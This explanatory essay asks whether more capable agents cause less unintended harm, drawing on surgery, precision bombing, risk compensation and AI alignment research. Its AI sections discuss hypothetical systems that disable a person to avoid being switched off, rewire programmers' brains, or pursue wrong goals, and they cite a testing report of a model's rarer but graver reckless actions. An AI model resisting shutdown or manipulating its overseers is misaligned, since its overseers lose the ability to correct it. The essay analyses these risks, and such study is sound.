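# Does greater capability make powerful agents cause less unintended harm?

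## What it means for capability to reduce unintended harm

Many people expect a more capable agent to do less accidental damage. An agent is anything that acts towards a goal, such as a surgeon, an army or an AI system. A more capable agent does what it intends more often and foresees more of the side effects, so it should hurt fewer bystanders. If that is right in general, part of the AI safety problem shrinks on its own as the systems improve.

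In surgery, greater skill goes with less unintended harm. For *Surgical skill and complication rates after bariatric surgery* (Birkmeyer, Finks and colleagues, 2013), twenty surgeons each submitted one video of a gastric bypass, a weight-loss operation, and at least ten fellow surgeons rated each video. The researchers then compared the ratings with the records of 10,343 patients. Among patients of surgeons in the bottom quarter for skill, 14.5 percent had complications and 0.26 percent died, compared with 5.2 percent and 0.05 percent in the top quarter. A review of surgical training, *Supporting laparoscopic general surgery training with digital technology*, describes a similar pattern in 61 stomach removals. A low skill score went with roughly six times the odds of a bad short-term outcome, though with so few cases the true figure could be anywhere from 1.6 to 26 times.

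Skill at one task does not always carry over to another. *Surgical skill in bariatric surgery* compared surgeons' ratings, based on videos of gastric bypass, with their complication rates in a different weight-loss operation, sleeve gastrectomy. The top-rated surgeons had complications in 5.7 percent of sleeve gastrectomies, and the bottom-rated surgeons in 5.5 percent.

Surgeons are also an easy test of the general idea, because nearly all of them want the patient to live. Guided weapons are a harder test, because the governments and commanders who ordered the strikes differed in how much risk to civilians they would accept. The weapons' accuracy rose enormously within a few decades, and people counted the civilian dead. Conetta (2017), in *'Precision warfare'*, an essay for the Project on Defense Alternatives, wrote that destroying a target might now take an eighth as many aircraft and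 2 percent as many weapons as in the Vietnam era. He added that this gives an air force the capacity to kill fewer civilians but does not determine whether it will.

### Capability, harm and restraint

Capability means how well an agent or tool can bring about an intended result. Unintended harm is damage outside the actor's goal. It includes harm nobody foresaw, such as when a bomb drifts off course and hits a house. It also includes harm the actor foresaw and accepted, such as the death of a guard's family when a commander attacks an arms depot knowing they live beside it.

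Philosophers use a standard pair of cases to distinguish deliberate harm from unintended harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* contrasts a terror bomber, who kills civilians to break the enemy's will, with a tactical bomber, who attacks a military target knowing that civilians nearby will die. Both may kill the same number, but only the terror bomber needs the deaths for the plan to work. According to the doctrine, the terror bomber's raid is impermissible, while the tactical bomber's can be permissible, but only if the good at stake is large enough. Plausible versions of the doctrine also require the actor to look for less harmful options. The philosopher Michael Walzer argues that the actor must also accept some extra risk, or give up some benefit, to reduce the harm.

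The line between intended and unintended harm is less clear in practice than in the textbook pair of cases. The psychologist Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to call a side effect intentional when they disapprove of it. That is a reason to count all the civilians a strike killed, and to be wary of counts that depend on someone's judgment about which deaths were accidents.

Armies estimate the civilian harm from a strike before they carry it out. In Just Security, an online forum on law and security, writers with military experience describe the American method, called collateral damage estimation. Staff check whether civilians are within the radius of a weapon's effects. If so, they try a guided bomb, a delayed fuse that lets the building's walls absorb the blast, or a different direction of attack. If civilians are still in range, staff estimate how many may be hurt or killed,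 and that number helps determine who may approve the strike. An estimate of two, for example, might require the decision to be made by a one-star general. The test under the law of armed conflict is also based on expectations. It compares the civilian harm an attacker expected, or should have expected, with the military advantage the attacker hoped for. A strike can therefore kill the two civilians it was expected to kill without anyone having made a mistake.

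The effect of greater capability depends on the kind of harm. Better aim prevents misses, while better foresight turns some unforeseen harm into foreseen harm, so that someone has to decide whether to go ahead. If the actor has already weighed and accepted the harm, capability helps only if it makes a less harmful option available and the actor takes it. If harm is the goal, as it is for a terror bomber, greater capability increases it.

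Restraint is that last element, the choice to hold back from an action, or to do less than one could, in order to avoid harm. It is easy to confuse with capability because both can lower the death toll. But greater precision reduces harm even when no one holds back, and a commander who has only crude bombs can still show great restraint by cancelling the raid.

### Total harm and harm per use

"Less harm" can mean less harm each time or less harm altogether. A simple identity links them:

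H = N × h

Total unintended harm is the number of uses (strikes, operations, tasks) multiplied by the average unintended harm per use. Suppose an improvement divides harm per use by a, while the number of uses grows by a factor of b. The new total is b/a times the old one, so total harm falls only if harm per use falls by a larger factor than uses rise.

In an example with invented numbers, harm per use falls from 10 units to 2, so a is 5.

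| Case | Uses | Harm per use | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the improvement | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| After, uses triple | 300 | 2 | 600 |
| After, uses grow fivefold | 500 | 2 | 1,000 |
| After, uses grow tenfold | 1,000 | 2 | 2,000 |

If each use causes 80 percent less harm, total harm falls by 40 percent if use triples, but it doubles if use grows tenfold. People who disagree about capability mostly disagree about what changes harm per use and the amount of use. Capability itself might bring restraint, actors might use it to act more, or restraint might come from aims and rules.

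Gallbladder surgery is a real example. From 1989, surgeons widely adopted a keyhole technique for removing the gallbladder, which was much safer than opening the abdomen. *Surgical rates and operative mortality for open and laparoscopic cholecystectomy in Maryland* (1994) uses discharge records from all 54 acute care hospitals in the state. Deaths per operation fell by a third, from 0.84 percent in 1989 to 0.56 percent in 1992. But the rate of operations rose 28 percent, to 2.17 per 1,000 residents, and the total number of deaths did not change significantly. These two changes alone imply a fall of about 15 percent in total deaths (0.67 × 1.28 is roughly 0.85), so growth in use seems to have offset about half of the gain, leaving a fall too small to detect. This growth was not inevitable, since the total number of gallbladder operations stayed stable in American veterans' hospitals when surgeons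 there switched to the keyhole technique in the early 1990s.

In the Maryland figures, patients who had the keyhole operation were younger and less likely to have an acutely inflamed gallbladder, so some of the fall in deaths per operation may have come from operating on healthier people. Because h is an average over the uses people choose, it can change when a new capability changes those choices. A new capability can also lead people to choose riskier uses. A surgeon who trusts the new technique may operate on patients whom nobody would have operated on before, and an air force that trusts its bombs may attack a building in a crowded street.

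The rate of harm also depends on what counts as one use. If a target once took fifty bombs and now takes one, harm per bomb could stay the same while harm per target drops by 98 percent. For weapons, the sensible unit is usually the strike on a target, since that is what a commander decides on.

An average can also hide the worst case. A thousand uses that each do 2 units of harm have the same average as 999 harmless uses and one catastrophe that does 2,000. The AI developer Anthropic illustrated this with a mountaineering comparison in its April 2026 testing report on the model Claude Mythos Preview. A seasoned guide is more careful than a novice, but clients hire the seasoned one for harder climbs in more remote places, and the added danger can outweigh the added care. Anthropic judged the model its best-aligned so far but also probably its greatest alignment-related risk, because reckless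 actions had become rarer but their consequences more serious.

A rise in total harm may be worth accepting if the benefits rise too. More gallbladder operations, for example, presumably relieved more people of gallstones. The identity covers only harm, so it doesn't show whether the harm was worth it.

### Accuracy, rules and thresholds

A guided weapon is a bomb or missile that corrects its course towards a chosen point, while an unguided bomb's path depends on its release and the wind. Guided munitions probably date back to the Second World War, and laser-guided bombs date back to the Vietnam War, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). The United States relied on guided weapons more heavily in the 1991 Gulf War than in any earlier conflict, and they have since largely replaced unguided ones in its operations. With satellite positioning, lasers and gyroscopes,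 guided weapons are reportedly accurate to under 3 metres, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Precision-Guided Munitions* (2020).

The usual measure of accuracy is circular error probable, or CEP. The US Department of Defense defines it, in *circular error probable*, as the radius of the circle within which half of a weapon's projectiles should fall. With a CEP of 3 metres, half the bombs should land within 3 metres of the aimpoint. If the misses follow a bell curve and scatter evenly in every direction, about 94 percent of the bombs land within twice the CEP and 99.8 percent within three times.

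A small CEP does not reduce two large sources of harm, the bomb's blast and the choice of aimpoint. According to Conetta, a 2,000-pound bomb kills or severely damages nearly everything within 35 metres, and a 500-pound bomb does so within 20 metres. Reducing a 2,000-pound bomb's typical miss from 10 metres to 3 therefore does little to protect a family 25 metres from the aimpoint. CEP measures how far bombs fall from where the crew aimed, so a bomb that hits a wedding party counts as accurate if the crew aimed there.

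Rules of engagement govern that choice. Human Rights Watch (2026) describes them as official directives on when, where, how and against whom forces may use force. They must comply with the laws of war but can be stricter. According to *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter of the US Army's handbook on operational law, they can bar a commander from using a particular weapon or tactic, but they never remove a unit's right to defend itself. They also serve purposes other than protecting civilians, such as avoiding escalation.

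According to the handbook, American commanders may generally use any weapon or tactic they have, with reasonable force, unless it requires higher approval or someone has restricted it. Once the proper authority declares a force hostile, troops may attack its members on sight, without waiting for a hostile act. Such a declaration can quickly multiply the number of strikes, even if the weapons stay the same.

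Political leaders can also shift the tone on rules of engagement quickly, while accuracy takes years of engineering to change. At a Pentagon briefing on the war with Iran on March 2, 2026, War Secretary Pete Hegseth promised "no stupid rules of engagement", as *Hegseth’s 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* (2026) recounts.

The threshold for using force applies earlier, when a government or commander decides whether to attack at all. It is how strong the reasons for attacking must be. In the identity, the threshold mainly affects N, while rules of engagement affect both N and h because they forbid some strikes and make others less destructive. Figures from the air war in Afghanistan can be used to separate N from h.

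### Failures of competence and failures of aim

With AI, the counterpart of the badly chosen aimpoint is a system that tries to do the wrong thing. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, told the AI risk podcast AXRP (2021) that a system is "intent aligned" if it is trying to do what its users want it to do. This definition leaves out how well the system succeeds.

In Christiano's example, an assistant buys apples for the boss, believing the boss likes them, but the boss prefers oranges. The assistant has failed but is still aligned. An aligned assistant can also misread an instruction or overlook a damaging side effect. These are failures of competence, and more knowledge or skill makes them rarer. In a failure of aim, the system pursues something its users do not want. More knowledge does not correct that aim, and greater skill makes the system better at achieving it.

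*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, draws a similar distinction between mistakes and misalignment. It defines a mistake as an AI causing harm without knowing that it will, such as when a system running a power grid overloads a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. In misalignment, the AI knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, and "knowingly" here is broad enough to include a bias picked up in training. The paper lists better capability as a remedy for mistakes, along with testing in stages, automatic checks on actions, and keeping AI away from extreme stakes. Shah and colleagues expect severe harm from mistakes to be much less likely than from misalignment or deliberate misuse, because ordinary safety engineering already works well against human error.

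Some researchers doubt that the distinction between being misinformed and having the wrong goal is clear enough to rely on so heavily. A system might watch people's behaviour, infer what they want, and get it badly wrong. One could say that it is trying to help but is misinformed, or that it is now pursuing a different goal. The answer matters because more capability would help in the first case and hurt in the second. A reasonable check is whether the system changes course when it gets better information about what people want, but that is hard to establish in advance.

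It is possible to measure something nearby. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave AI models the same task many times, usually at least thirty, and split their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of an error that repeats from run to run, and variance is the part that changes. In models from 2025, variance made up a larger share of error as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. In one model family, larger models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions and tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

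The paper treats bias as a sign that a system consistently pursues the wrong goal, and scatter as closer to an industrial accident. This mapping is loose because bias can also come from a factual error. A model that has learned a false fact about chemistry may give the same wrong answer thirty times in a row, and training it on correct information would fix the problem.

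## The view that more capable agents are more restrained

On one view, most unintended harm comes from a lack of skill. An air force that cannot hit a factory has to bomb the district around it, and a machine that misunderstands an order may carry it out in a way nobody wanted. A more skilled agent can achieve its goal with less destruction and can better foresee the damage it is about to do. Air-power writers have argued this about guided weapons, and several scientists have argued something similar about AI.

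### From accuracy to fewer bystanders

An air force with more accurate bombs needs fewer of them to destroy a target. Since each bomb lands close to its aimpoint, it can also have a smaller warhead. Fewer and smaller explosions should harm fewer people who live nearby.

Bombing in the Second World War was extremely inaccurate. The air-power historian Richard Hallion, in *Precision Guided Munitions and the New Era of Warfare*, describes a raid in the summer of 1944 in which 47 American bombers attacked the Yawata steelworks in Japan. They dropped 376 bombs, and one hit the target area, more than a kilometre from the aimpoint. That autumn, only 7 percent of the bombs that the US Eighth Air Force dropped fell within about 300 metres of their aimpoints. Hallion also gives the number of unguided 2,000-pound bombs needed for a 90 percent chance of hitting a target of about 18 by 30 metres:

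| War | Typical miss (CEP) | Bombs | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second World War | 1,000 m | 9,070 | 3,024 |
| Korea | 300 m | 1,100 | 550 |
| Vietnam | 120 m | 176 | 44 |

These figures are calculated, not taken from records of raids. Bombs scatter over an area, so when the typical miss distance is much larger than the target, the number of bombs needed grows roughly with the square of that distance. Between Korea and Vietnam, the typical miss distance fell by a factor of 2.5 and the number of bombs needed fell by a factor of 6.25, which is 2.5 squared.

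Laser guidance cut the number much further. Over seven years, the Americans lost dozens of aircraft attacking the Thanh Hoa bridge in North Vietnam. In May 1972, four flights of F-4 fighters brought it down with laser-guided bombs. Conetta, relying on Hallion's paper, estimates that a target might now take 2 percent as many weapons as in the Vietnam era. Two percent of 176 is three or four bombs, and NATO used an average of 2.8 guided weapons for each aimpoint it destroyed in the 1995 air campaign in Bosnia.

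Tamar Mehuron's *Evolution of Precision Strike* (2001) charts US Air Force figures that show the same fifty-to-one ratio for bridges. Destroying a bridge took 200 tons of unguided bombs in Vietnam, and 4 tons of guided bombs in the 1991 Gulf War and over Serbia in 1999. But the first laser-guided bombs had already cut the figure to 12.5 tons in Vietnam, so later weapons needed about a third of the tonnage of those early guided bombs.

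Averages across a whole war are also less impressive than the best cases. The Defense Department and manufacturers had claimed that one laser-guided bomb could destroy one target. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress, found that the Gulf War air campaign did not demonstrate this. On average, the attackers delivered 11 tons of guided weapons and 44 tons of unguided ones for each target they destroyed. In the 1999 Kosovo war, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, guided weapons made up 35 percent of the weapons used in ground attacks but accounted for 74 percent of the targets destroyed. That is about five times as many targets per weapon as unguided bombs destroyed, though commanders may have used the two on different kinds of target. By the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a B-2 bomber could reliably destroy with one 2,000-pound bomb what had taken 1,000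 bomber sorties in 1944, according to *Understanding the Past, Present, and Future of U.S. Precision Strike*, published by the Washington defence think tank CSBA.

The history gives less support to the claim that greater accuracy leads to smaller warheads. A crew that trusts its bomb to land within 3 metres can often use a 500-pound bomb where it once needed a 2,000-pound one, and by Conetta's figures the smaller bomb devastates about a third of the area. But Conetta argues that large warheads were central to the success of guided weapons, which became effective once at least half of them landed close enough for the blast to reach the target. He compares them to a well-aimed shotgun, not a sharpshooter's rifle. In 2001 Air Force planners were working on a 250-pound bomb, but Mehuron wrote that it would have the explosive power of a 2,000-pound one. Such a bomb would let an aircraft carry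 more weapons but would not reduce the danger to people near the target.

Air-power writers nonetheless argue that war itself has changed. Hallion called it "significantly more humane" because attackers could destroy equipment and spare the people beside it. After the Gulf War, an Iraqi battalion commander told an American interrogator that air attacks had hit all his unit's vehicles and equipment but killed only one of his soldiers. Phillip Meilinger, a retired Air Force pilot, judged one guided weapon equivalent to hundreds of unguided bombs. In *Sanctuary from Above* (2015), he called modern air warfare an "increasingly efficient, effective, and humane tool of foreign policy". In 2016 President Obama said the United States was using its "extraordinary technology" to conduct "the most precise air campaign in history" against the Islamic State. An investigation covered by Democracy Now!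 disputed such claims.

Meilinger credited cautious rules of engagement, better sensors and better communications as well as the weapons. He noted that of 35 air strikes that harmed civilians in Afghanistan in 2006 and 2007, the military had planned only two in advance. The others came when troops under fire called for help, and crews often bypass the usual checks in that situation. On this account, a capable air force does less harm when it has time to use its information.

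In *Chasing Success* (2016), Sarah Sewall, a former Pentagon official writing for the Air Force's research institute, makes the more guarded claim that modern American-led air campaigns kill "surprisingly few" civilians by historical standards. In her account, technology made this possible, but people chose to develop and use it that way. The Air Force mainly wanted to keep air power attractive to political leaders, who had restricted its use after strikes killed civilians in the 1990s. Hallion gives an example from 1991, when an accurate strike on the Al Firdos bunker in Baghdad killed several hundred people sheltering there. After the outcry, the strategic air campaign against the city stopped for ten days. Even a self-interested attacker therefore has a reason for restraint, at least while outsiders can see the damage and penalize the attacker for it.

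### Robots without fear

Ronald Arkin, a Georgia Tech roboticist who has worked under contract with the US Army, applies the argument to soldiers. He starts from the premise that people can behave badly under pressure. ASIS International's *Are Robot Soldiers More Ethical than Humans?* (2008) cites an Army Medical Command finding that stressed, angry or grieving troops were more likely to say they had mistreated civilians.

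A robot could lack these weaknesses. Engineers can build it without an instinct for self-preservation, so it would not lash out in fear, according to a New York Times report quoted in Episcopal Café's *Giving combat drones ethical judgment*. It could also lack anger and "scenario fulfillment", people's tendency to fit new information to what they already expect. A soldier at a checkpoint may shoot at an approaching car because waiting could be fatal, but a robot can wait because the army would lose only a machine.

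Arkin argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that robots could reduce civilian deaths if they behave better than human soldiers, even if they are not perfect. He has argued in IEEE Spectrum that there may then be a "moral imperative" to use them. In one of his examples, a robot pilot spots a tank at the entrance to a cemetery where civilians have gathered. It holds its fire, and later attacks another tank in a more remote place.

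The robot at the cemetery holds back because someone programmed it to. Arkin said engineers would first have to program rules into robots for matters such as when to fire on a tank and how to distinguish civilians. Good sensors and the absence of fear make such rules easier to follow, but people still have to choose them.

### Clever enough to understand people

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that weighing conflicting goals and reading intentions in context are part of intelligence, rather than extras that an engineer might forget to install. His essay *We're told to fear robots* (Popular Science, 2018), adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*, responds to writers on AI risk who have long imagined a powerful machine that takes its orders literally. Told to make people happy, it puts everyone on a dopamine drip. Pinker calls such scenarios self-refuting because they require people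 brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it, and an AI that can rewire brains but makes elementary mistakes about what people meant. In a passage quoted in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, he calls a system that pursues one goal and ignores all others "artificially stupid".

This argument combines premises about prediction, understanding and cost, and a system could satisfy any one of them without the others.

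The premise about prediction is that a more capable agent foresees more of its side effects. The computer scientist Yann LeCun said in April 2026 that almost none of today's AI agents can predict the outcomes of their actions, and that acting without such predictions "might be dangerous" (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). LeCun wants to give agents a world model, which predicts how an imagined action would change the present state of the world. In one of Pinker's scenarios, an AI floods a town while controlling the water level behind a dam. With a good world model, the AI would foresee the flood before opening the gates. An agent of any design has more chances to avoid the side effects it foresees, so the premise does not depend on LeCun's low opinion of current systems.

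The premise about understanding is that a more capable agent works out what people meant. Richard Loosemore defends it in the most detail, in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014). He argues that a superintelligent AI would know that its concepts are vague, its knowledge can go out of date and its reasoning can go wrong. If it concluded that benevolence meant drugging everyone by force, and its programmers objected, it ought to suspect an error in its reasoning. Loosemore thinks the frightening scenarios depend on a machine that knows it is fallible but treats its conclusions as beyond doubt. He prefers designs that weigh many weak constraints at once, as he believes human minds do, so that one badly written goal cannot dominate.

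Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI risk researcher whom Loosemore quotes at length, had already answered an earlier version of this argument. He argued that an AI does not independently review its code and correct the programmers' mistakes. An instruction to do what the programmers mean can itself contain a mistake. An AI that had to maximise their satisfaction with its code might do so by rewiring their brains. Loosemore replies that an AI required to consult its programmers before acting would not rewire them first. This reply is fair if the requirement works as intended, but then much of the safety comes from the requirement.

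The disagreement depends on how the AI treats its goal. If the goal is its best guess at what people want, an objection from the programmers is evidence that the guess is wrong, and a more intelligent system will make better use of that evidence. An AI with a fixed goal can understand that the programmers meant something else and still have no reason to change what it does.

One premise of this view is that greater capability makes damage easier to avoid. It appears in a 2019 online exchange among AI researchers, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Stuart Russell described a simple mathematical model in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee and a person might switch it off. The robot's best plan includes disabling the person first if it can. The neuroscientist Tony Zador objected that killing people would be risky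 for a robot of limited power, because they might retaliate. He argued that an all-powerful robot would have countless alternatives that worked just as well, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch.

Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is another outcome he wants to prevent. Zador also overlooks that a robot indifferent to harm has no reason to prefer a harmless plan over a harmful one that works equally well. When a harmless plan takes little extra effort, slight concern for bystanders is enough for an agent to choose it, but some concern is still necessary.

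*Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2025) describes a case from Afghanistan that has both elements. In 2010 Houston Cantwell, an American F-16 pilot, saw a convoy come under fire from buildings in a town. The rules allowed him and his wingman to drop 500-pound bombs on the buildings, but they held back for fear of killing civilians. The enemy fire was doing little damage, and a gunship better suited to the job arrived 15 minutes later and destroyed the firing positions. The gunship reduced the risk of waiting, and the pilots cared enough about the townspeople to wait.

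### What the argument takes for granted

An agent can predict well, understand its instructions and have cheap alternatives without wanting to avoid harm. LeCun's own design treats that wish as a separate part. In his slides for the Brown lecture, LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, describes an agent that searches for actions to complete a task while "guardrail objectives" impose safety constraints. In simplified form, the agent chooses the action a that minimises

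T(s′) + G(s′), where s′ = f(s, a)

Here f is the world model, which predicts the next state s′ from the current state s and the action. T is the penalty for leaving the task undone, and G is the penalty for breaking a guardrail. Better prediction improves f, but if the designers leave something people value out of both T and G, that improvement gives the agent no reason to protect it.

LeCun expects designers to include guardrails, since leaving them out would be like building a car without brakes. In the 2019 debate, Russell answered that companies already give powerful systems the wrong objectives, such as maximising clicks on social media. LeCun replied that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell said this proved his point, because Facebook had initially chosen the wrong objective. The example also shows that people can correct such a mistake, at least when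 they notice it and still control the system.

Pinker's essay has a similar problem. He argues that a superintelligent AI wouldn't necessarily seek power, because being smart is not the same as wanting something. By the same reasoning, an AI could understand exactly what people meant and not want to do it. This possibility follows from the orthogonality thesis.

The optimistic view also assumes that the amount of activity stays roughly the same, because enough extra strikes or tasks would cancel the gain from making each one less harmful. According to CSBA, a B-2 bomber that needs only one bomb for a target can strike up to fifteen more on the same mission. Hallion saw the ability to use force closer to civilians than ever before as one of the advantages guided weapons gave leaders.

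In 2017 Kyle Bogosian, who had served in the artillery and opposed campaigning for a ban on autonomous weapons, considered the problem that governments may go to war more often if they lose machines instead of soldiers. Assuming that half of all war casualties are civilians, he calculated that robots would increase total casualties only if replacing soldiers with machines reduced a war's losses, as governments weigh them, by more than a third. He thought total casualties could rise or fall. But his total includes soldiers, whom the robots would protect. If each war harmed as many civilians as before, more wars would harm more civilians.

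## The view that capability is spent on more and riskier action

Critics of guided weapons believe that attackers treat the safety they gain from better accuracy as an allowance and spend it.

Conetta argues that better targeting makes wars more frequent, encourages attacks on targets where civilians are in more danger, and makes it easier to bring down a whole state, with deadly results.

### More wars, riskier targets and collapsed states

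A government deciding whether to attack considers how many of its own people will die, the expense, and the anger that civilian deaths provoke. Accurate weapons reduce all three, so some wars it would once have rejected become acceptable. Conetta points out that since the Cold War the United States has conducted air campaigns in a dozen countries, none of which threatened its existence. But the Soviet collapse also removed a rival that might have fought back, so we can't tell from this list how much accurate weapons contributed.

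Walsh and Schulzke (2018), in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, explain the mechanism with a standard theory of bargaining. Suppose two governments dispute something worth 1. If they fight, the attacker wins it with probability p, at a cost of a to itself and d to the defender. The attacker prefers any deal that gives it more than p − a, and the defender prefers any deal that gives the attacker less than p + d. The range of deals that both prefer to war therefore has a width of

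(p + d) − (p − a) = a + d

Drones reduce the attacker's expected losses because no pilot is at risk. This narrows the range of settlements that both sides would prefer to war, so negotiations are more likely to fail. But Walsh and Schulzke note that accurate weapons also inflict greater losses on the enemy, which widens the range. The theory alone therefore does not show that drones make war more likely, and Walsh and Schulzke used survey experiments to test how drones affect public support.

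In *The Moral and Ethical Implications of Precision-Guided Munitions* (2007), Murray, a US Air Force officer, considers the extreme case of a weapon that never causes unintended damage. Murray thought such a weapon could change the principle behind American decisions to go to war from "avoid war where possible" to "avoid casualties where possible", which permits any war with few enough deaths. After the Kosovo war, Bernard Trainor, a retired Marine general, had warned that air power might become "too attractive for future generations of decision makers". But Murray also expected Americans to become less tolerant of the remaining deaths as weapons became more precise, perhaps even the deaths of enemy soldiers. If both happened, wars could become more frequent while each strike did less harm.

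Conetta's question about riskier targets concerns harm per use. Suppose a commander will accept up to two expected civilian deaths per strike. With unguided bombs, attacking a remote depot would kill one civilian and attacking a building in a crowded street would kill ten, so the commander attacks only the depot. Guided bombs cut these figures to 0.1 and 2, so the commander now attacks both. Attacking either target now kills far fewer civilians than before, but average deaths per strike have risen slightly, from 1 to 1.05, and total deaths have more than doubled. These numbers are invented, but any fixed limit on acceptable harm can produce this effect.

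The bombs are also still large. According to Conetta, a 2,000-pound bomb exploding in the open has an 83 percent chance of incapacitating an unprotected soldier within 100 metres, and a 55 percent chance between 100 and 200 metres. He lists strikes that mistakenly hit hospitals, refugee camps, farm workers and wedding parties, and argues that attackers might not have attempted any of these strikes without undue confidence in precision. That is hard to establish, because in some cases the attackers may have mistaken civilians for fighters, as people with cruder weapons also do.

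State collapse is the largest harm on Conetta's list. Accurate weapons let an attacker destroy a government's command posts and infrastructure quickly, before anything is ready to replace them. Conetta argues that rapid victories in Iraq and Afghanistan led to chronic chaos, and that the intervention in Libya fed conflict across the Sahel. He says precision warfare should be judged by the 160,000 dead in Afghanistan and 300,000 in Iraq. These totals include fighters and people killed by all sides, and ground troops helped topple both governments, so accurate bombing could have led to only some of the deaths. Still, counting only the civilians killed by each bomb would miss the deaths that followed from the collapse of a hospital system or a police force.

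### How much of the gain people use up

Economists have studied the same pattern in road safety, where they call people's tendency to respond to protection by taking more risk "risk compensation". From 1966, American rules required seat belts and other safety equipment in new cars. In 1975 Sam Peltzman argued that drivers had responded by driving more recklessly. In Peltzman and Strong's interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he recalls finding that the rules caused more accidents but milder ones, so driver deaths did not change.

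The reasoning does not require drivers to be foolish. In a simplified version of the usual model, a driver chooses a speed s to maximise

V(s) − P(s) × L

where V is the value of arriving sooner, P is the chance of an injury and L is what that injury would cost the driver. A seat belt lowers L, so driving faster becomes worthwhile. The driver may end up safer, equally safe or even less safe, depending on how much faster they go. Pedestrians get no protection from the seat belt, so they simply face faster cars. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, summarises Peltzman's conclusion as a saving of lives inside cars offset by extra deaths outside them.

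A weapon that protects only its pilot is like a seat belt, while better accuracy is more like better brakes because it also protects bystanders at any given level of use. A drone both protects its pilot and improves accuracy, so it is hard to predict how much of its safety benefit an attacker will offset by using it more often or in riskier ways.

Later studies of drivers disagree about the size of the offset. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some riskier driving, but the equipment's engineering benefits appeared to far outweigh it. *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996, including 271 who switched to a car with an airbag. Safety-conscious drivers were more likely to have airbags and antilock brakes, so a simple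 comparison would have made the equipment look better than it was. The researchers allowed for this and found that the equipment had no significant effect on collisions or injuries. They concluded that drivers had traded the added safety for faster trips.

The data are too limited to support that conclusion. The sample contained 614 accidents with property damage alone and only 16 with an evident injury or worse. Engineers had expected airbags to reduce the chance of injury by about 20 percent, and 16 cases are too few to reliably detect a reduction of that size. Airbags also don't prevent crashes, so if drivers had become much more reckless, collisions should have increased.

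In motor racing, drivers may completely offset safety improvements. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that safety changes in Formula One between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged. The essay *Notes on risk compensation* suggests why racing differs from ordinary travel. A racing driver who goes slightly faster may win, while reckless flying would save airline passengers little more than a few minutes and a little money. People offset more of a safety gain when they can benefit more from taking extra risk. By this reasoning, an air force that became more accurate would offset much of the safety gain if it had many targets it had avoided for fear of killing civilians, but not if it had run out of worthwhile targets.

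Peltzman thinks people should wear seat belts, and he now calls his paper "a primitive piece of work". But he says his critics dispute only the size of the offset, not its existence.

The rebound effect is the equivalent in energy use. A more efficient car makes each mile cheaper, so its owner drives more. If the car uses half as much fuel per mile and the owner drives 20 percent further, fuel use falls by 40 percent instead of 50. The extra driving cancels a fifth of the expected saving, which is a rebound of 20 percent. By the same measure, the rebound in Maryland's gallbladder surgery was about 50 percent. Total use rises only if the rebound exceeds 100 percent. The economist William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that this had happened with coal as more efficient steam engines spread through British industry.

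### Moral hazard and the duty to protect soldiers

Moral hazard is the extra risk people take when someone else would bear the loss, as when the owner of an insured car stops locking it. The philosopher John Kaag and the political scientist Sarah Kreps applied the idea to war in their New York Times essay *The Moral Hazard of Drones*. A government that attacks by drone does not risk its own pilots, so it has less reason to ask whether to attack at all. Kaag and Kreps compare drones to the ring of Gyges in Plato's *Republic*, which lets its wearer escape punishment by becoming invisible.

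They give an example from the Obama administration. The War Powers Resolution, a 1973 law, limits how long a president can wage war without Congress's approval. When asked about continued strikes abroad, the administration used the attackers' safety to argue that the strikes did not violate the law, since they involved no American ground troops, no American casualties and no serious threat of them.

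Kaag and Kreps also argue that accuracy may make leaders "lax in their moral decision-making" about whom to target, in a passage quoted in Foreign Policy In Focus' *As Drones Grown More Precise Their Targets Become Increasingly Vague*. A strike can be aimed at exact coordinates even when the target was chosen under a term such as "contingent threat", which can cover almost anyone. Walzer thought the United States had in fact relaxed its rules for drone strikes, by presidential decision and without public debate.

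The philosopher Bradley Strawser gave the best-known reply in *Moral Predators* (2010). He argues that those who send soldiers to do something justified should protect them as far as possible, provided the protection does not stop them from acting justly. Since drones offer that protection, he concludes that commanders are obliged to use them where they can, just as they would be wrong to send soldiers into danger for no reason.

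Strawser's argument is about how to carry out an attack that is already justified, while Kaag and Kreps are concerned with which attacks a government will order, so both could be right. In Cato Unbound's *Reply to Wittes and Singh* (2012), for example, the peace researcher David Cortright does not object to keeping troops safe, but he fears that cheap and effective weapons will weaken the moral and political limits on using force. That fear alone would also count against body armour and field hospitals, which few people would withhold to make war less tempting. The argument therefore better supports stricter control over the decision to attack than withholding protection from soldiers.

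A lower threshold for using force can also have good effects. Di Nucci's *Drones and the Threshold for Waging War* discusses an argument by Zack Beauchamp and Julian Savulescu that fear of casualties kept the United States from intervening in Rwanda and made its intervention in Kosovo less effective. Drones might make such humanitarian interventions more likely. An additional drone strike could also replace a much larger operation, such as an invasion.

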